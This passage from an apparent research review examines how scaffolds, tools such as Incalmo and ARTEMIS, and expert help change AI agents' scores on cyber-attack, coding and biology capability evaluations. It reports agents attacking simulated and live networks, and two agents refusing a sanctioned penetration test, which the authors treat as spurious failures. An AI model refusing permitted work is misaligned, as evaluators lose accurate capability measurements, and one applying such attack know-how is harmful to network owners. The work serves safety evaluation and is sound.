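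*Beyond the Model* found the same trend on that leaderboard. OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with a stronger model. Much of this decline could be because stronger models have fewer failures left to fix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent, so a gain of 13.6 points removed 29% of its failures. Opus 4.5 fails only 23% of the tasks, so a scaffold that removed the same share of its failures would add less than 7 points, about half as much.

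Stronger evidence comes from a task that separates the scaffold's work from the model's. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali et al., 2026) studied a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data source and has to retry failed requests, fetch every page and remove duplicates. The original scaffold did all of this automatically, so a simple script with no language model scored 96.8, almost as high as the 97.5 for Claude and Kimi.

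The researchers then left these steps to the model and scored the records for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974, while Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B scored zero. The original scaffold therefore helped the strongest model very little but accounted for nearly all of the weakest models' performance, as the convergence hypothesis predicts. But collecting records is routine, and a programmer can fully automate it. The same method won't work for steps that nobody knows how to write down in advance.

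Other comparisons show that weak models depend heavily on their scaffolds. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a study in which Zhao and colleagues tested three lightweight coding models in six open-source scaffolds. One model's scores on 100 software-repair tasks differed by up to 44 points between scaffolds. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites *Harness-Bench* (2026) as finding that weaker models are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

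### Large gaps on harder tasks

Li and colleagues' own results from October 2026 are less favourable to the hypothesis. They ran five current models in four scaffolds that work with any model: OpenHands, Pi, DeepSeek's scaffold and openJiuwen. The table gives the results on one of their three benchmarks, a set of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, with one scored run per task. The last column shows how many times higher the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were in the best scaffold than in the worst.

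| Model | Fewest tasks solved | Most tasks solved | Gap in points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Pi, 19 | OpenHands, 36 | 27.0 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenHands, 31 | Pi, 38 | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Pi, 20 | DeepSeek's scaffold, 27 | 11.1 | 1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenHands and Pi, 7 | openJiuwen, 18 | 17.5 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenHands, 2 | DeepSeek's scaffold, 6 | 6.3 | 3.2 |

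Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are among the strongest models, but Claude did far worse in the lean Pi scaffold, while Astra did best in it. Astra's advantage in Pi is only seven tasks and could be chance, but Claude's loss is too large to dismiss so easily. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the smallest gap in points between its best and worst scaffolds because it solved very few tasks. Its odds of success were still three times as high in the best scaffold as in the worst, although that ratio is very uncertain with so few successes. If the danger threshold for this test had been 5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have crossed it in its best scaffold but not in its worst.

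The transcripts show where some of the differences came from. Pi's shell has no default time limit, and in 34 runs across two benchmarks the agent got stuck on a final command that never returned. Astra largely avoids this problem because it sets its own time limit on most commands in Pi. OpenHands stopped 55 runs because the model kept repeating the same failing action, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had left out a required part of an edit command. These are spurious failures, so a careful evaluator who read the logs would probably find a smaller gap between scaffolds than Li and colleagues, who deliberately kept the default settings.

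The developers' own agents did about as well as the best alternatives. Claude Code beat the best of the four other scaffolds by 1 and 3.5 points on two benchmarks and lost to OpenHands by 8 points on Terminal-Bench 4. With Astra, Codex trailed the best alternative by 2 to 5 points on all three benchmarks. These comparisons slightly favour the alternatives because they use the best of four noisy scores. The public standard and the developer's standard would have produced similar results here if the evaluator had tried several public scaffolds. An evaluator who used only Pi for Claude would have understated its score on Terminal-Bench 4 by 27 points.

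*PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, reports a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while the scores of the weaker GLM-5.1 stayed within 1 point across all four scaffolds. Codex is a rival developer's agent, which few people would choose for eliciting Claude's capabilities. The result shows that a strong model can still do badly in a scaffold that doesn't suit it, but it is weaker evidence about the gap between two sensible choices.

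On open-ended programming tasks, elaborate scaffolds can help strong models more than weak ones. *Beyond the Model* ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, all without reasoning, in mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. OpenCode's advantage shrank with stronger models for repairing reported bugs. It grew with stronger models for building a whole program or using an unfamiliar codebase, where only the more capable models could reliably use the extra features. Bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine that strong models can already carry out. Building a program takes many more decisions, and a weak model may fail to follow a complicated workflow.

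*Harness-Zero* (2026) gives a clear example of an elaborate scaffold hurting a weak model. It compared a scaffold produced by an automatic search with a design in which a second copy of the model reviews the agent's steps and can replace them. The design with the reviewer scored 1 point higher with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 1 lower with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 12 lower with the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Qwen reviewer replaced two thirds of the steps it examined, mostly for the worse. So an elaborate scaffold that doesn't help this year's model may still help next year's.

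### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard the tasks were for each model. Scaffolds score similarly near a benchmark's ceiling, as on SWE-Bench Pro V2, but some of the gaps are large on the harder Terminal-Bench 4. An inability argument rests on tasks that the model mostly fails, so results near the ceiling of a coding benchmark offer little reassurance.

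Tool access explains another part. Opus's 28-point gap on GAIA shrank to about 1 point when the tools were the same, and GPT-6 Astra's large gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from keeping its reasoning between turns. Strong models seem to need less advice on how to proceed, but they still can't read a page without a tool that opens it, or use reasoning that the scaffold has deleted. If that's right, prompts and role-playing sub-agents will matter less as models improve, but tools, memory and time limits will matter as much as they do now.

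*Beyond the Model* partly supports this. When it added five components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, proper file tools and sub-agents with task-specific roles gave the most consistent improvements, while general-purpose sub-agents and context compression could make results worse. Adding all five took a modest amount of engineering and produced decent gains even with fairly strong models, 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These gains were most of the advantage of a full commercial-style scaffold.

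Differences in budget also complicate the comparison, because elaborate scaffolds often cost more to run. But a higher cost doesn't guarantee a better result. On Terminal-Bench 4, Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek's scaffold, where it solved five fewer tasks. Scaffolds can also affect scores when budgets are equal. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports that in Claw-SWE-Bench, which fixes the prompt and the budget, changing the scaffold moved scores by 27.4 points and changing the model moved them by 29.4.

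The measured difference between two scaffolds probably depends most on the quality of the weaker one, as it seemed to in the comparisons with shipped agents. That would explain why METR found little difference between well-tuned scaffolds, while Gundlach and colleagues found enormous differences using a weak baseline. There is reasonably good evidence that well-made scaffolds now perform similarly on software tasks with strong models, but poor evidence for the stronger claim that any plain loop is good enough. None of these studies includes a scaffold that a determined attacker spent months building for a dangerous task.

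### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment could borrow most of its design from two recent studies. When *MedicalHarness* (2026) swaps scaffolds, it keeps the tasks, the model version, the serving software, the context window, the deadline and the random seeds fixed. It then splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the scaffold, the combination of the two, and chance. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also equalises tool permissions, budgets and stopping conditions, and runs every task four times. To test the convergence hypothesis, researchers would need a few additions:

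1. Test several generations of one model family, with reasoning switched on.
2. Compare a plain loop with the best public agent, the developer's agent and a scaffold that engineers have adapted to each model for a fixed number of hours.
3. For each model, use tasks that it solves 30 to 70% of the time in the plain loop, so that neither the floor nor the ceiling hides a difference. Choose them from separate runs, because tasks picked for a low score tend to improve by chance on the next run.
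4. Run everything twice, once with the same tools in every scaffold and once with each scaffold's own tools. The version with equal tools isolates the effect of the loop and prompts, and the other measures the gap that an attacker could exploit.

Detecting whether the gap between scaffolds shrinks would take a large experiment. If the true gap between the plain loop and the best scaffold is 15 percentage points for an old model and 5 for a new one, the experiment must detect a 10-point change. With success rates near 50% and n independent runs of each model in each scaffold, the standard error of that change is about 1/√n. An 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level would require about 780 runs of each combination, or roughly 195 tasks with four attempts each. Comparing scaffolds on the same tasks would reduce that number somewhat. By the same formula, the smallest change that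 could be reliably detected is about 17 points with Starace's 258 Level 2 runs per combination, and about 35 points with Li and colleagues' 63 runs on Terminal-Bench 4.

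## Specialised tools for cyber and science tests

A general coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex can already use much of the software that security professionals use, because its shell can run any command-line program. That is enough for some tests. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no cyber expertise can now solve all of its CTF tasks in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. But security professionals also use programs that are hard to operate through a simple shell tool, such as debuggers and graphical consoles, and chemists and biologists use software that coding agents don't include.

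An evaluator therefore has to decide which tools to add. Leaving out ordinary tools can make a model fail a test it could otherwise pass, but a tool designed around the test can produce a success that reflects the designer's work more than the model's ability.

### Tools that a plain command line can't operate

A typical scaffold returns a command's output to the model only when the command has finished. But a debugger or a connection to a remote server keeps waiting for another instruction until the user closes it. The scaffold therefore waits until it reaches its time limit and ends the session, and the model gets almost no information.

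EnIGMA solves this problem by keeping the session open between turns. The agent starts a debugger or a remote connection, sends a line, reads the reply and decides what to send next. *debug-gym* (2025), a test environment for debugging agents, also distinguishes tools that finish in one turn from tools that an agent has to use over several consecutive turns. EnIGMA's developers say their interactive tools helped substantially in finding vulnerabilities, although Palisade's agent later beat EnIGMA's score on InterCode-CTF without using those tools.

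An agent that is given a debugger may not be able to use it well. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (Daxerer, Glock and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies of this. In *debug-gym*, access to a Python debugger lowered the repair rates of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but raised those of reasoning models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a study of the agent InspectCoder, the repair rate was 67.9% when extra software kept track of the debugger's state and 25.7% when the agent used the debugger directly. An evaluator who had only installed the debugger would have measured less than half the repair rate that the agent could reach.

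Daxerer and colleagues then tested whether current models still need a debugger. They planted 610 single-line faults in 144 short Python programs and rewrote the programs without changing their behaviour, so that agents couldn't rely on having seen the exact code. By reading the rewritten programs, agents found 96.7% of the faults with the model Luna 6, 97.9% with Qwen 3.8 and 99.9% with Sol 6.1. When the researchers told the agents to run the programs and use the debugger, Luna 6 rose to 98.8% and Qwen 3.8 to 99.2%, while Sol 6.1 stayed the same. This took 15 to 27 times as many tokens. When the tools were optional, agents opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs. They ran short scripts far more often, and Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 still got most of the improvement.

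The gains look small because of the ceiling effect, but the tools removed about 60% of the remaining errors for Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8. The same reduction on a harder test would raise a score of 20% to 68%, though a tool may not help as much there. The agents in this experiment also had the source code and a precise description of what each program should do. Many hacking tasks provide only a compiled program, and a debugger may then be the most practical way to see what it does. An evaluator therefore has good reason to offer a debugger, but little reason to require the agent to use it.

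### Incalmo and attacks on whole networks

Incalmo does more than connect a model to existing tools. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, tested whether agents could attack a network in which the target lies several machines away from the entry point. Agents with a shell mostly failed. In the logs of the best shell agent on two networks, 47 to 90% of tasks, depending on the model and the network, had nothing to do with reaching the target. The agent also used the wrong commands for some relevant tasks, and long outputs filled its context.

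In Incalmo, the model plans using five general tasks, such as scanning a network or gaining access to another machine. Software with no language model in it turns each task into specific commands. Other components record what the agent has discovered, suggest routes to the target and manage the machines it already controls.

To test this design, Singer and colleagues built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They first tried several existing systems on ten of the networks. These systems included CAI, which had outperformed Palisade's own agents in a hacking contest. The best was a plain shell agent whose prompt they had written with an expert at a leading AI developer. They then ran that agent and Incalmo on all 40 networks with Claude Sonnet 4, giving each five trials per network, with each trial lasting up to 75 minutes.

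| Result with Claude Sonnet 4 | Networks, shell agent | Networks, Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one target reached in at least one trial | 3 | 37 |
| At least one target reached in all five trials | 0 | 28 |
| At least half of the targets reached across the five trials | 0 | 21 |
| Every target reached across the five trials | 0 | 9 |

The first row is lenient, since one target in one trial counts as success, but Incalmo was far ahead on the stricter measures too. Its successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model calls. However, the networks had no active defenders and contained only known vulnerabilities.

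Singer and colleagues also removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. Without the five general tasks, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks, even though the models could still use 19 prepared low-level actions and request suggested routes. Without access to the records and suggested routes, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. In a third experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed on all three networks when it had to carry out all five tasks itself instead of handing them to the conventional software. It succeeded on all three when the only task it took over was gaining access to further machines.

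Much of Incalmo's success therefore comes from software that its developers wrote. With that software, each of the ten models, from small ones such as GPT-4o mini to Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. Smaller models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the networks, while larger models with the shell agent succeeded on two. In this experiment, changing the toolkit made more difference than changing the model.

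The toolkit may also have fitted the test too closely. Anthropic, which worked on Incalmo with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, acknowledged after a test on ten networks that they had built some of the tools with those scenarios in mind. It said that a threat to real networks would require more tools. The larger set of 40 networks is somewhat reassuring, because an algorithm generated 30 of them. Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40, and so on at least 27 of the generated ones, so it can evidently handle layouts that nobody designed by hand. But the same team chose the kinds of weakness in those networks, so the result is better evidence about planning than about how many real weaknesses the toolkit covers.

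Newer models depend less on specialised tools. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with only a shell and standard open-source tools. In two of five trials, the model took all the simulated personal data from a copy of the network that hackers breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 3.5, with the same kind of shell, had given up before finding any targets.

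For the Equifax network, testing an older model with a specialised toolkit gave early warning of what a later model could do without one. Developers could use such results to estimate the margin they need for future scaffolds. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes the Incalmo networks among the company's advanced risk evaluations. It would be risky to assume that the newest models have nothing to gain from a toolkit, because CyberScoop reports that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step corporate network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

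### ARTEMIS on a live network

Simulated networks are usually tidier than real ones. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with ten security professionals on a university's working network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active work. The university's IT staff knew about the test, and the researchers watched the agents throughout. Participants scored points for each valid weakness they reported, and more for serious and technically difficult ones.

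Lin and colleagues also built an agent for the purpose, ARTEMIS. Every agent ran on the same kind of machine as the professionals, with the same security software, so ARTEMIS is specialised mainly in how it organises the work. A supervisor keeps a list of tasks and assigns them to sub-agents, which are modified copies of Codex. The scaffold writes a separate prompt for each sub-agent, and another module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. If the supervisor decides it has finished before time runs out, the scaffold summarises its progress and starts a new session.

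| Participant | Model | Reports submitted | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | None | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS | Several | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | None | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

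The version of ARTEMIS that used several models beat nine of the ten professionals. The three GPT-5 results are more useful for judging scaffolds because the model is the same. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS beat five professionals, Codex beat two, and CyAgent, an agent made for the Cybench hacking tasks, beat none. An evaluator who used only CyAgent would have concluded that GPT-5 was worse at this work than every professional in the study.

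The scores are still weak evidence of how much the scaffold added. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS had six valid reports, while Codex and CyAgent had four each, and Lin and colleagues say their samples were too small for proper statistical tests. Codex also stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, whereas the researchers scored ARTEMIS on ten hours of work. Some of its lead may therefore come from working longer. An easy way to test this would have been to restart Codex with a summary of its progress until it had also worked for ten hours.

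Other agents scored nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA, an agent built for testing web security, refused the task. ARTEMIS ran the same models without any refusals, so those two zeros are spurious failures. Incalmo had worked on 37 of 40 simulated networks, but it found nothing on this real one, at least as Lin and colleagues ran it, because its fixed sequence of tasks stalled at an early stage. An evaluator who treated Incalmo as the best network-attack scaffold would have been badly misled.

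A standard benchmark would not have revealed ARTEMIS's advantage either. On Cybench, GPT-5 scored 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They think ARTEMIS helps little on single-machine puzzles because it improves planning in large environments and adds no security knowledge.

ARTEMIS also lacked an ordinary tool, a graphical web browser. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical weakness in a remote console with a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS missed it. The lack of a browser helped on an older server, whose page modern browsers refused to load. The professionals gave up, while ARTEMIS reached the page from the command line. Attackers can use both a graphical browser and the command line, so a test meant to show that a model lacks a capability should provide both.

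ARTEMIS is harder to treat as an independent tool because Lin and colleagues report designing a "v2 scaffold" after studying how one of the strongest professionals had worked on this network. It is unclear whether the scored runs used that version. If they did, some of the score reflects what the researchers learned from someone who had already attacked the same target.

### Science agents

There is less evidence of this kind for science. *ChemToolAgent* (2024) tested language models on chemistry problems with and without a set of chemistry tools. The tools significantly improved results on specialised tasks but not on general questions. Errors with tools were the most common kind on specialised tasks, while reasoning errors were more frequent on general questions. The models are now old, but the result is a reason to run science tests with and without tools and keep the higher score.

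Recent biology benchmarks usually provide professional software from the start. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives agents the software they need to complete molecular biology tasks and check their own work, and grades the answers automatically. Major AI companies have used it to test their models. It reports that agents match or exceed expert baselines. Because this result measures the model and software together, evaluators can't tell from it how much the software contributed or how far a model would fall short in a general coding agent.

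The choice of tasks can also favour agents with tools. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) uses analyses that are common in biology and easy to describe as code and calls to existing programs. These are realistic tests of ordinary work, but a high score on them is weaker evidence about tasks for which nobody has written a program.

*Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows* (2026) compares eight agents using the same model family, test machine and grader. This is a sound way to compare scaffolds, but the scoring is less suitable for a safety test because it gives 60% of the weight to completing the requested workflow and 40% to the biological result. An agent with a perfect biological result that completed only 30% of the workflow would score 58% (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 100%).

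*Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026) similarly recommends withholding full credit for a correct answer if the agent skipped the required tools. This makes sense if the purpose is to find out whether scientists can trust the work. But in a dangerous capability test, an agent that gets the harmful result in an unexpected way has still succeeded, so the evaluator should record the result separately from the method. The paper also recommends that benchmark reports state which claims their results can't support. For example, success at analysing existing data doesn't establish that an agent would be useful in a laboratory.

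### When a tool becomes a solution

Security professionals and attackers normally use tools such as debuggers and network scanners, so a model's failure without them is arguably weak evidence about its abilities. Anthropic lists password crackers and network scanners among the tools that a model might use in a cyberattack. Palisade's reruns support this view, since its agent solved three fewer tasks when the team left out the extra software packages.

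The opposing view is that a tool can contain the solution. If an expert writes software that performs every difficult step, and the model only has to choose between five options, a high score mostly measures the expert's skill. Incalmo's ablations support this view, since connecting GPT-4o mini to the toolkit did not teach the model to attack networks.

For an inability argument, though, it doesn't matter much whether the skill behind a success came from the model or from Incalmo's developers. Incalmo's code is public, so attackers can use it, and the damage would be the same either way. An evaluator therefore can't exclude a tool just because it gives the model too much help.

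Two narrower objections survive. The first is that a tool may work only on the test, in which case the score overstates the danger. The second is that the tool may work equally well with an older model, in which case the new model adds little to the existing danger. The studies above suggest three questions that help with the first objection:

1. Do practitioners ordinarily use the tool?
2. Did its authors build it before they saw the test tasks?
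3. Does it help on tasks that its authors had not seen?

| Tool | Ordinary use | Built before the tasks were seen | Help on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugger | Yes | Yes | Small gains on short programs |
| Incalmo | Uses standard security software, but is itself a research tool | Partly | Large on generated networks, none on the live network |
| ARTEMIS | A research tool built partly from Codex | Unclear | None on Cybench |

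The questions shouldn't carry equal weight. If practitioners use a tool every day, the evaluator should include it without further argument. A tool they don't use every day may still belong in the evaluation, since attackers can write their own software or download a research project. The second and third questions help more with interpreting a success than with choosing tools. If a toolkit was built around the test and fails elsewhere, the evaluator should discount a high score and repeat the test on new tasks. A low score with such a toolkit is still informative, because the model failed despite having more help than most attackers would.

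Hints are the clearest case of supplying part of a solution. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that it had missed. It found at least three with the most detailed hints, but at most one when told only which machine to examine. They concluded that ARTEMIS could usually exploit a weakness once told what to look for, and that its main difficulty was recognising the pattern. An attacker wouldn't have those hints, so the successes don't show that ARTEMIS could have carried out the attacks alone, though they do show which step a better tool or a knowledgeable person would have to supply.

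An evaluator can address the second objection by keeping the toolkit and replacing the new model with an older one, or with a simple script like the one that did so well on the trade-records benchmark. Singer and colleagues didn't replace the planner with a script in their ablations, but they tried Caldera, an automated attack system with more than 1,000 actions and no language model. It made little progress on their networks, so planning probably isn't trivial. But Caldera lacks Incalmo's components, so this is only an indirect check.

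Suppose a developer's danger threshold is 20%, and a new model scores 8% in a general coding agent but 35% with a public toolkit. The inability argument fails because attackers can download the toolkit. If an older, widely available model scores 33% with the same toolkit, the developer could still argue that releasing the new model adds little risk. If the older model scores 10%, that argument fails too, because most of the danger comes from the new model.

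## Whether expert human help belongs in the test

A skilled person can improve an agent's performance as much as a good toolkit can. Real attackers can provide that help, as GTG-1002's human operators did. In most of the tests described above, the agent works alone, so it may score lower than it would with a skilled person's help. Whether an evaluator should include human help depends on the kind of help and on what the developer wants to claim.

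### Four kinds of help

The mildest kind of human help is fixing a broken run, such as restarting a test machine that crashed. This corrects the test more than it helps the agent, and careful evaluators such as METR already repair spurious failures.

A hint is information the agent hasn't found, such as which file contains a flaw. Splitting a task into subtasks also gives hints, since the agent learns from each question what to look for next. In selection, the agent proposes several actions and a person picks one, contributing judgement but no ideas of their own. In joint work, the person takes part throughout and may set the direction, interpret results and carry out some steps.

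A developer might claim that an agent can't do the harm alone, that it wouldn't help an expert much, or that it wouldn't help a novice much. Each claim permits different help:

| Kind of help | Full autonomy | Assistance to an expert | Assistance to a novice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a broken run | Yes, if the fault belongs to the test | Yes | Yes, if the fault belongs to the test or a novice could fix it |
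| Hint or subtask | No | Yes, if the expert could think of it | Only if a novice could think of it |
| Selection | No, except to estimate a rare success | Yes, with an expert choosing | Yes, with a novice choosing |
| Joint work | No | Yes, with an expert | Yes, with a novice |

The two claims about assistance also need a comparison with people who don't have the agent. Suppose an expert solves 50% of a set of tasks alone and 60% with an agent that solves 20% by itself. The agent adds 10 percentage points, which a reader couldn't calculate without the expert's solo score.

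### Measuring help in bits

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimated how much human help an agent needed to complete a task. An expert chose among actions sampled from the model, and the researchers expressed the amount of help in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so picking the only good option out of eight takes three bits.

A simple version of such a calculation starts with q_i, the share of the agent's proposals at step i that would keep the run on course. Choosing a good one supplies log2(1/q_i) bits, and the help over a run of n steps is:

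B = log2(1/q_1) + log2(1/q_2) + … + log2(1/q_n)

An agent that picked at random from its own proposals would finish with probability q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n, which equals 2^(−B). This assumes that one bad action ruins the run and that the shares don't depend on which good actions came before.

For example, suppose an agent needs 20 steps to set up a mail server. Any proposal will do on 16 of them, but only one proposal in eight is good on each of the other four. The expert supplies 4 × 3 = 12 bits, and the agent's chance of finishing alone is 1 in 4,096. An evaluator would probably need thousands of unaided runs to see one success. If an expert chooses among the agent's proposals, a single run can show that the agent can propose every step.

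The estimate depends heavily on how many of the rejected proposals would also have worked. If four of the eight were good at each difficult step, the expert supplied only one bit each time, and the agent's chance of finishing alone is 1 in 16. An evaluator who counted three bits for every choice would underestimate that chance by a factor of 256. The estimate would also be too low if the agent could have recovered from a bad action. Both errors could lead the evaluator to conclude wrongly that the model lacks a dangerous capability, so the evaluator should continue some runs from the rejected proposals to see whether they succeed.

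Bits also don't measure how much skill a choice takes. Picking one action out of eight supplies three bits, whether any beginner could do it or only a few specialists could. In the mail server example, 12 bits would be reassuring about an agent working alone but not about a skilled attacker, who would only have to make four good choices.

### Cybench's guided mode

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) gave agents hints in the form of subtasks in *Cybench*, a benchmark of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. Each task has an unguided mode, in which the agent has to find the flag, and a guided mode, in which it first answers a series of questions.

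One task, MOTP, involves a login page that asks for a one-time password. The questions ask which file contains the account details, which file contains the flaw, which operator in that file is at fault, what type of value gets past the check, and finally what the flag is. GPT-4o answered the second question with the wrong file but still captured the flag. The third question names the correct file, so it revealed the answer GPT-4o had missed.

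The guided score counts only the final question, which makes it comparable with the unguided score. With one attempt per task, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved without guidance (of 40) | Tasks solved with guidance (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 3 | 6 |
| Mixtral 8x22b Instruct | 3 | 2 |
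| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B Chat | 2 | 3 |

Together, the models solved 31 tasks without guidance and 35 with it. The differences for individual models are small enough to be due to chance. The turn limits also differed. An unguided agent had 15 turns in total, while a guided one had five for each question, or up to 25 on MOTP. The per-question limit may have helped guided agents on tasks with many questions and hurt them on tasks with a long final step.

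The benefit was clearer in a second experiment, which counted the best of three attempts. Using a scaffold that kept its terminal session open, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved eight tasks without guidance and 11 with it. The hardest task it solved without guidance had taken the first human team 11 minutes, while the hardest it solved with guidance had taken just over two hours. In the default scaffold, it solved seven tasks with or without guidance. An agent may therefore benefit little from guidance that its tools don't let it act on.

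On Cybench's hardest task, which took the first human team almost 25 hours, no model succeeded even when the questions pointed to the right kind of attack. This is better evidence of inability than an unguided failure, because the agents were missing more than one idea. However, these models are now old, and GPT-5 has since solved nearly half of the benchmark.

### People and agents in a live competition

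*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared people using AI with agents working alone. The researchers ran a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges worth 7,700 points. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use an AI assistant that offered three Claude models. The researchers also ran four autonomous agents with the same models, allowing up to three attempts per challenge.

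The best agent, a proprietary one running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges for less than $100. Its score of 4,900 points would have put it second among the human teams. Its developers then worked with the agent on the five challenges it had failed, which Tang and colleagues call "pair hacking". Together they solved two more and raised the score to 5,700, enough for first place.

For one of those two, Tang and colleagues describe what the person did. The challenge was a program with a graphical window, but the agent's test machine had only a command line. The agent had used up its budget trying to make the program run. A person with experience in reverse engineering stepped in three times:

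1. They told the agent to stop trying to run the program and to study its code.
2. They supplied a word list that the agent couldn't download because a firewall blocked it.
3. They checked the agent's decryption logic and prompted it to look at more of the code. The agent then found and reproduced the thousands of random-number calls that it needed to recover the flag.

The word list fixed a broken run, and the advice to stop running the program might have been unnecessary on a machine with a display. Only the last intervention clearly depended on expertise. A better test environment might therefore have provided part of the benefit without human help.

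Some of the gain could also be luck. If the agent had a 15% chance of solving each of the five challenges on another unaided attempt, it would have solved at least two of them about 16% of the time. The agent had already failed three times on each, so its actual chances may have been lower. An evaluator could separate the effect of help from the effect of trying again by giving the agent the same extra time without human help.

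The choice of scaffold mattered more in this contest than human help did. With Sonnet 4.5, the agent made for Cybench solved 3 challenges and Claude Code solved 11. An evaluator with a weak scaffold would probably do better to replace it before hiring an expert to steer the agent.

Human involvement doesn't always raise the score. The top agents beat most of the human teams, even though many competitors could use the same models. People often gave the assistant a whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this" and ran its suggested commands without assessing them. They rejected fewer than 1% of those commands after review. In effect, they were passing text between the model and the computer, which an autonomous agent does faster.

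Skill with AI seems to have mattered a lot. Participants with more experience using AI on security problems succeeded in 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. The less experienced users also ran into 91% of the errors caused by safety restrictions, often because of how they phrased a request. Participants rated their own experience, and researchers didn't assign it at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this gap. Still, an evaluator who recruits whoever is available could get a lower score than the agent would get alone.

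### Research tasks at OpenAI

Human help is also common in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. According to later figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents completed 13% of such tasks without intervention in March 2026 and 35% in October.

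A score for unaided work can therefore leave out much of what a team gets from an agent. If agents completed 20% of tasks alone and half of all successes involved help, the total success rate would be 40%. But the agent may not have needed the help, since a researcher may step in to save time. OpenAI's figures also come from its own classifier and cover tasks that its staff chose to delegate, so they may not apply to a fixed test.

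The success rate with expert help is probably more relevant to the risk that AI speeds up research inside a company, because the company's researchers will be there to help. The success rate without help matters more for the risk that an agent acts without anyone's knowledge.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model's test score can also be a poor guide to how much the model helps a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a working laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet and leading language models, and the other only the internet. Over eight weeks, both groups attempted tasks that modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

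Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with internet only (6.6%). The models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, and the researchers had access to versions without safety classifiers, so neither low benchmark scores nor the classifiers explain the result.

The trial doesn't rule out a benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, but the observed rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which allows for anything from a moderate disadvantage to a large benefit. People with models also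 tended to get further through the steps of each task. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

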